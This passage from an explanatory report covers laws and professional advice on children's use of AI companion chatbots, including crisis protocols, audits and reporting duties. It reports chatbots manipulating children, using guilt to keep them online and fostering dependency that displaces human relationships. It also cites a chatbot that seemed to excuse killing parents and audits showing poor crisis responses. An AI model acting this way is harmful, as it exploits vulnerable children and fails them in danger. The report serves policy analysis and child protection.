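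Other governments have written broader rules that are harder to apply. The EU's ban covers AI systems that exploit a child's age to distort the child's behaviour, which could include a companion that uses guilt to keep a child from logging off. But the ban requires actual or likely significant harm, which would be hard to show for a girl who tells her mother slightly less each month. China's draft rules addressed displacement more directly, barring companies from making the replacement of human contact a design goal. They also required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an AI service for emotional companionship.

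Britain has not yet settled what counts as an "intimate functionality". Diciu reported for the radio station LBC that an earlier government consultation would look at the "emotionally dependent relationships" young people may form with chatbots, but the plan announced in June emphasised romance and sex. McStay suggests borrowing from a technical standard published that month by the IEEE, an engineering association. The standard separates *weak empathy*, which detects and responds to a person's emotions, from *strong empathy*, which involves feeling something and taking responsibility. Its central concern is chatbots that blur the two. Its 29 recommendations include explaining this difference to new users and looking for early signs of dependency. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he is hardly a neutral judge, and companies can ignore it unless regulators adopt it. But it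 describes chatbots that comfort a child over a quarrel, which a rule about sexual role-play leaves out.

### Crisis procedures

SB 243 prohibits companies from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone in California, adult or child, without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. When a child is in immediate danger, Adam's Law also requires a company either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents, but a company that chooses the crisis line does not have to.

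A company that does alert a parent must also tell the child, and it may not send the alert if that could put the child at risk of serious harm. This exception is meant for children like Amara, the fictional 14-year-old with an abusive father, but it protects them only if the software recognises what they have said about home. If a company learns that a child has seriously self-harmed or died after conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

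Crisis protocols may not work in practice. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite an audit that tested consumer chatbots on simulated adolescent crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. Fewer than half the responses were clinically appropriate. The chatbots recognised that the teenager needed more help in 60% of responses and named a specific service in 36%. Companion chatbots did considerably worse than general assistants. These protocols are very important for children in danger, but they weren't designed for a child who calmly tells a chatbot that they eat lunch alone every day.

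### Reports and audits

From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were in trouble, or if chatbots offered a hotline even to users who were only having a bad day. It also won't show whether anybody called.

Under Adam's Law, a company that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. Independent auditors must examine its compliance by 2029 and every two years after that, or sooner if an update increases the risk to children. The company must publish a summary of the results and send a separate one to the state attorney general, who can demand the full report for cause. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, which may spare many of the smaller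 companion apps.

Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues had called in March 2026 for independent tests using standard crisis scenarios, with published results, explicit failure thresholds and retesting after major updates. The audits in Adam's Law meet part of this demand, since they must describe how the company tested its safeguards, but they set no failure threshold. They will also reveal little about emotional development, because companies must assess psychological harm only if it is severe and foreseeable. A family that sues over emotional harm must show that the child suffered serious emotional distress, which excludes a child who has only lost practice at calming herself or making up with friends. Lawmakers may have had good reason for this limit, as a court could hardly award damages because a child never learned to settle a quarrel.

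Regulators are also gathering information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into several AI companies about the potential risks their chatbots pose to children. Such an inquiry may lead to enforcement but does not itself impose rules. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (24 November 2026) covers the regulator's research and analysis on how people in Britain use AI companions and what that could mean for online safety. It includes a discussion paper, which creates no duties. Ofcom research released the same month found that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Ofcom can act only on harms that the Online Safety Act covers, and any change to its powers is up to the government and Parliament.

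### What professional bodies advise

The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry gives the firmest advice. *AI Chatbots* (July 2026), its fact sheet for parents, describes AI companions as unsafe for children and recommends that parents strongly consider restricting or removing access. It advises parents to discourage teenagers from using companions until they are mature enough, and to watch teenagers with depression or other mental health problems more closely. It also suggests that parents use AI tools with their children.

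The fact sheet cites no studies. Its warning that AI companions can keep children from learning social skills at the right age is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Parents can still follow the advice as a precaution, since a child with friends and attentive parents gives up little by not using a companion. The advice is harder to apply to a child who has neither, and it doesn't cover children who use ChatGPT for homework and also confide in it about heartbreak.

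Paediatricians are less strict. In *How AI Chatbots Affect Kids*, written for the American Academy of Pediatrics in August 2025, Parga-Belinkie says she thinks children and teenagers can use AI safely if their parents stay involved. She suggests that parents calmly ask which chatbots a child likes and whether one has ever said anything creepy or false, and offer to look at the chats together. She advises that younger children use AI in a shared room. To make chatbots less tempting, she recommends everyday time together, such as family meals, car rides and being around after school.

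Parga-Belinkie supports her warnings with two news reports, one of a chatbot that seemed to excuse killing parents over screen time and one of a 14-year-old's suicide. These reports show that such cases can happen, but not how common they are. Her advice about meals and car rides is better supported by the small study of whom adolescents confide in. But she advises telling children to share private matters only with parents, relatives or trusted friends. That could leave a child whose family is the problem with fewer places to turn, unless an adult also mentions teachers, doctors and helplines.

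In a June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, the American Psychological Association asked developers to build safeguards into chatbots that simulate human relationships, so that the chatbots don't displace or interfere with real relationships. The advisory is the judgment of an expert panel and is based more on general psychology than on trials of chatbots with teenagers.

*Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, *JAMA Pediatrics*, May 2026) sorts the risks into five groups: data harvesting, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and dependence. On attachment, it recommends that a chatbot's friendly manner always serve a particular purpose, such as tutoring or therapy, and never build a bond for its own sake. This is a better test than whether a chatbot sounds warm. Under it, a coaching chatbot could tell a boy it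 was sorry his classmates laughed at him if this helped him plan how to respond, but it should not tell him that it would always be there.

Radesky and colleagues recommend that doctors ask, without judgment, which AI products a child has tried and when the child thinks it is all right to use them for life questions. If a teenager is looking for companionship, the doctor should address the underlying reason, perhaps by helping them find a club or another offline activity that suits their interests. Young people who use AI for mental health support should get a referral to counselling and a crisis line number.

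Radesky and colleagues call their framework preliminary and acknowledge that research is limited. Their evidence on overtrust includes a 2021 study of voice assistants, in which 41% of children aged 6 to 10 thought they could trust one with a secret. For dependence, they cite the four-week ChatGPT trial, which involved only adults. They reason from developmental psychology that teenagers who avoid difficult moments with people will lose practice at them, but nobody has yet tested this by following young chatbot users over time.

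Guidance documents rarely examine how AI affects the way children form relationships and attachments. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025. Only 5.26% explored the topic, according to Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*. That percentage would fit two documents out of 38. Most discussions start with safety, meaning privacy, bias, misinformation and online protection. The review ends in 2025, so it does not include the 2026 advice from psychiatrists and from Radesky's team.

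Shah and Murphy-Reuter want researchers to find out how children's bonds with AI form and change, and which designs strengthen human relationships instead of replacing them. They describe a 5-year-old whose talking toy ran low on battery and told him to find a charger. The toy did not suggest asking a grown-up, so he began searching the house by himself.
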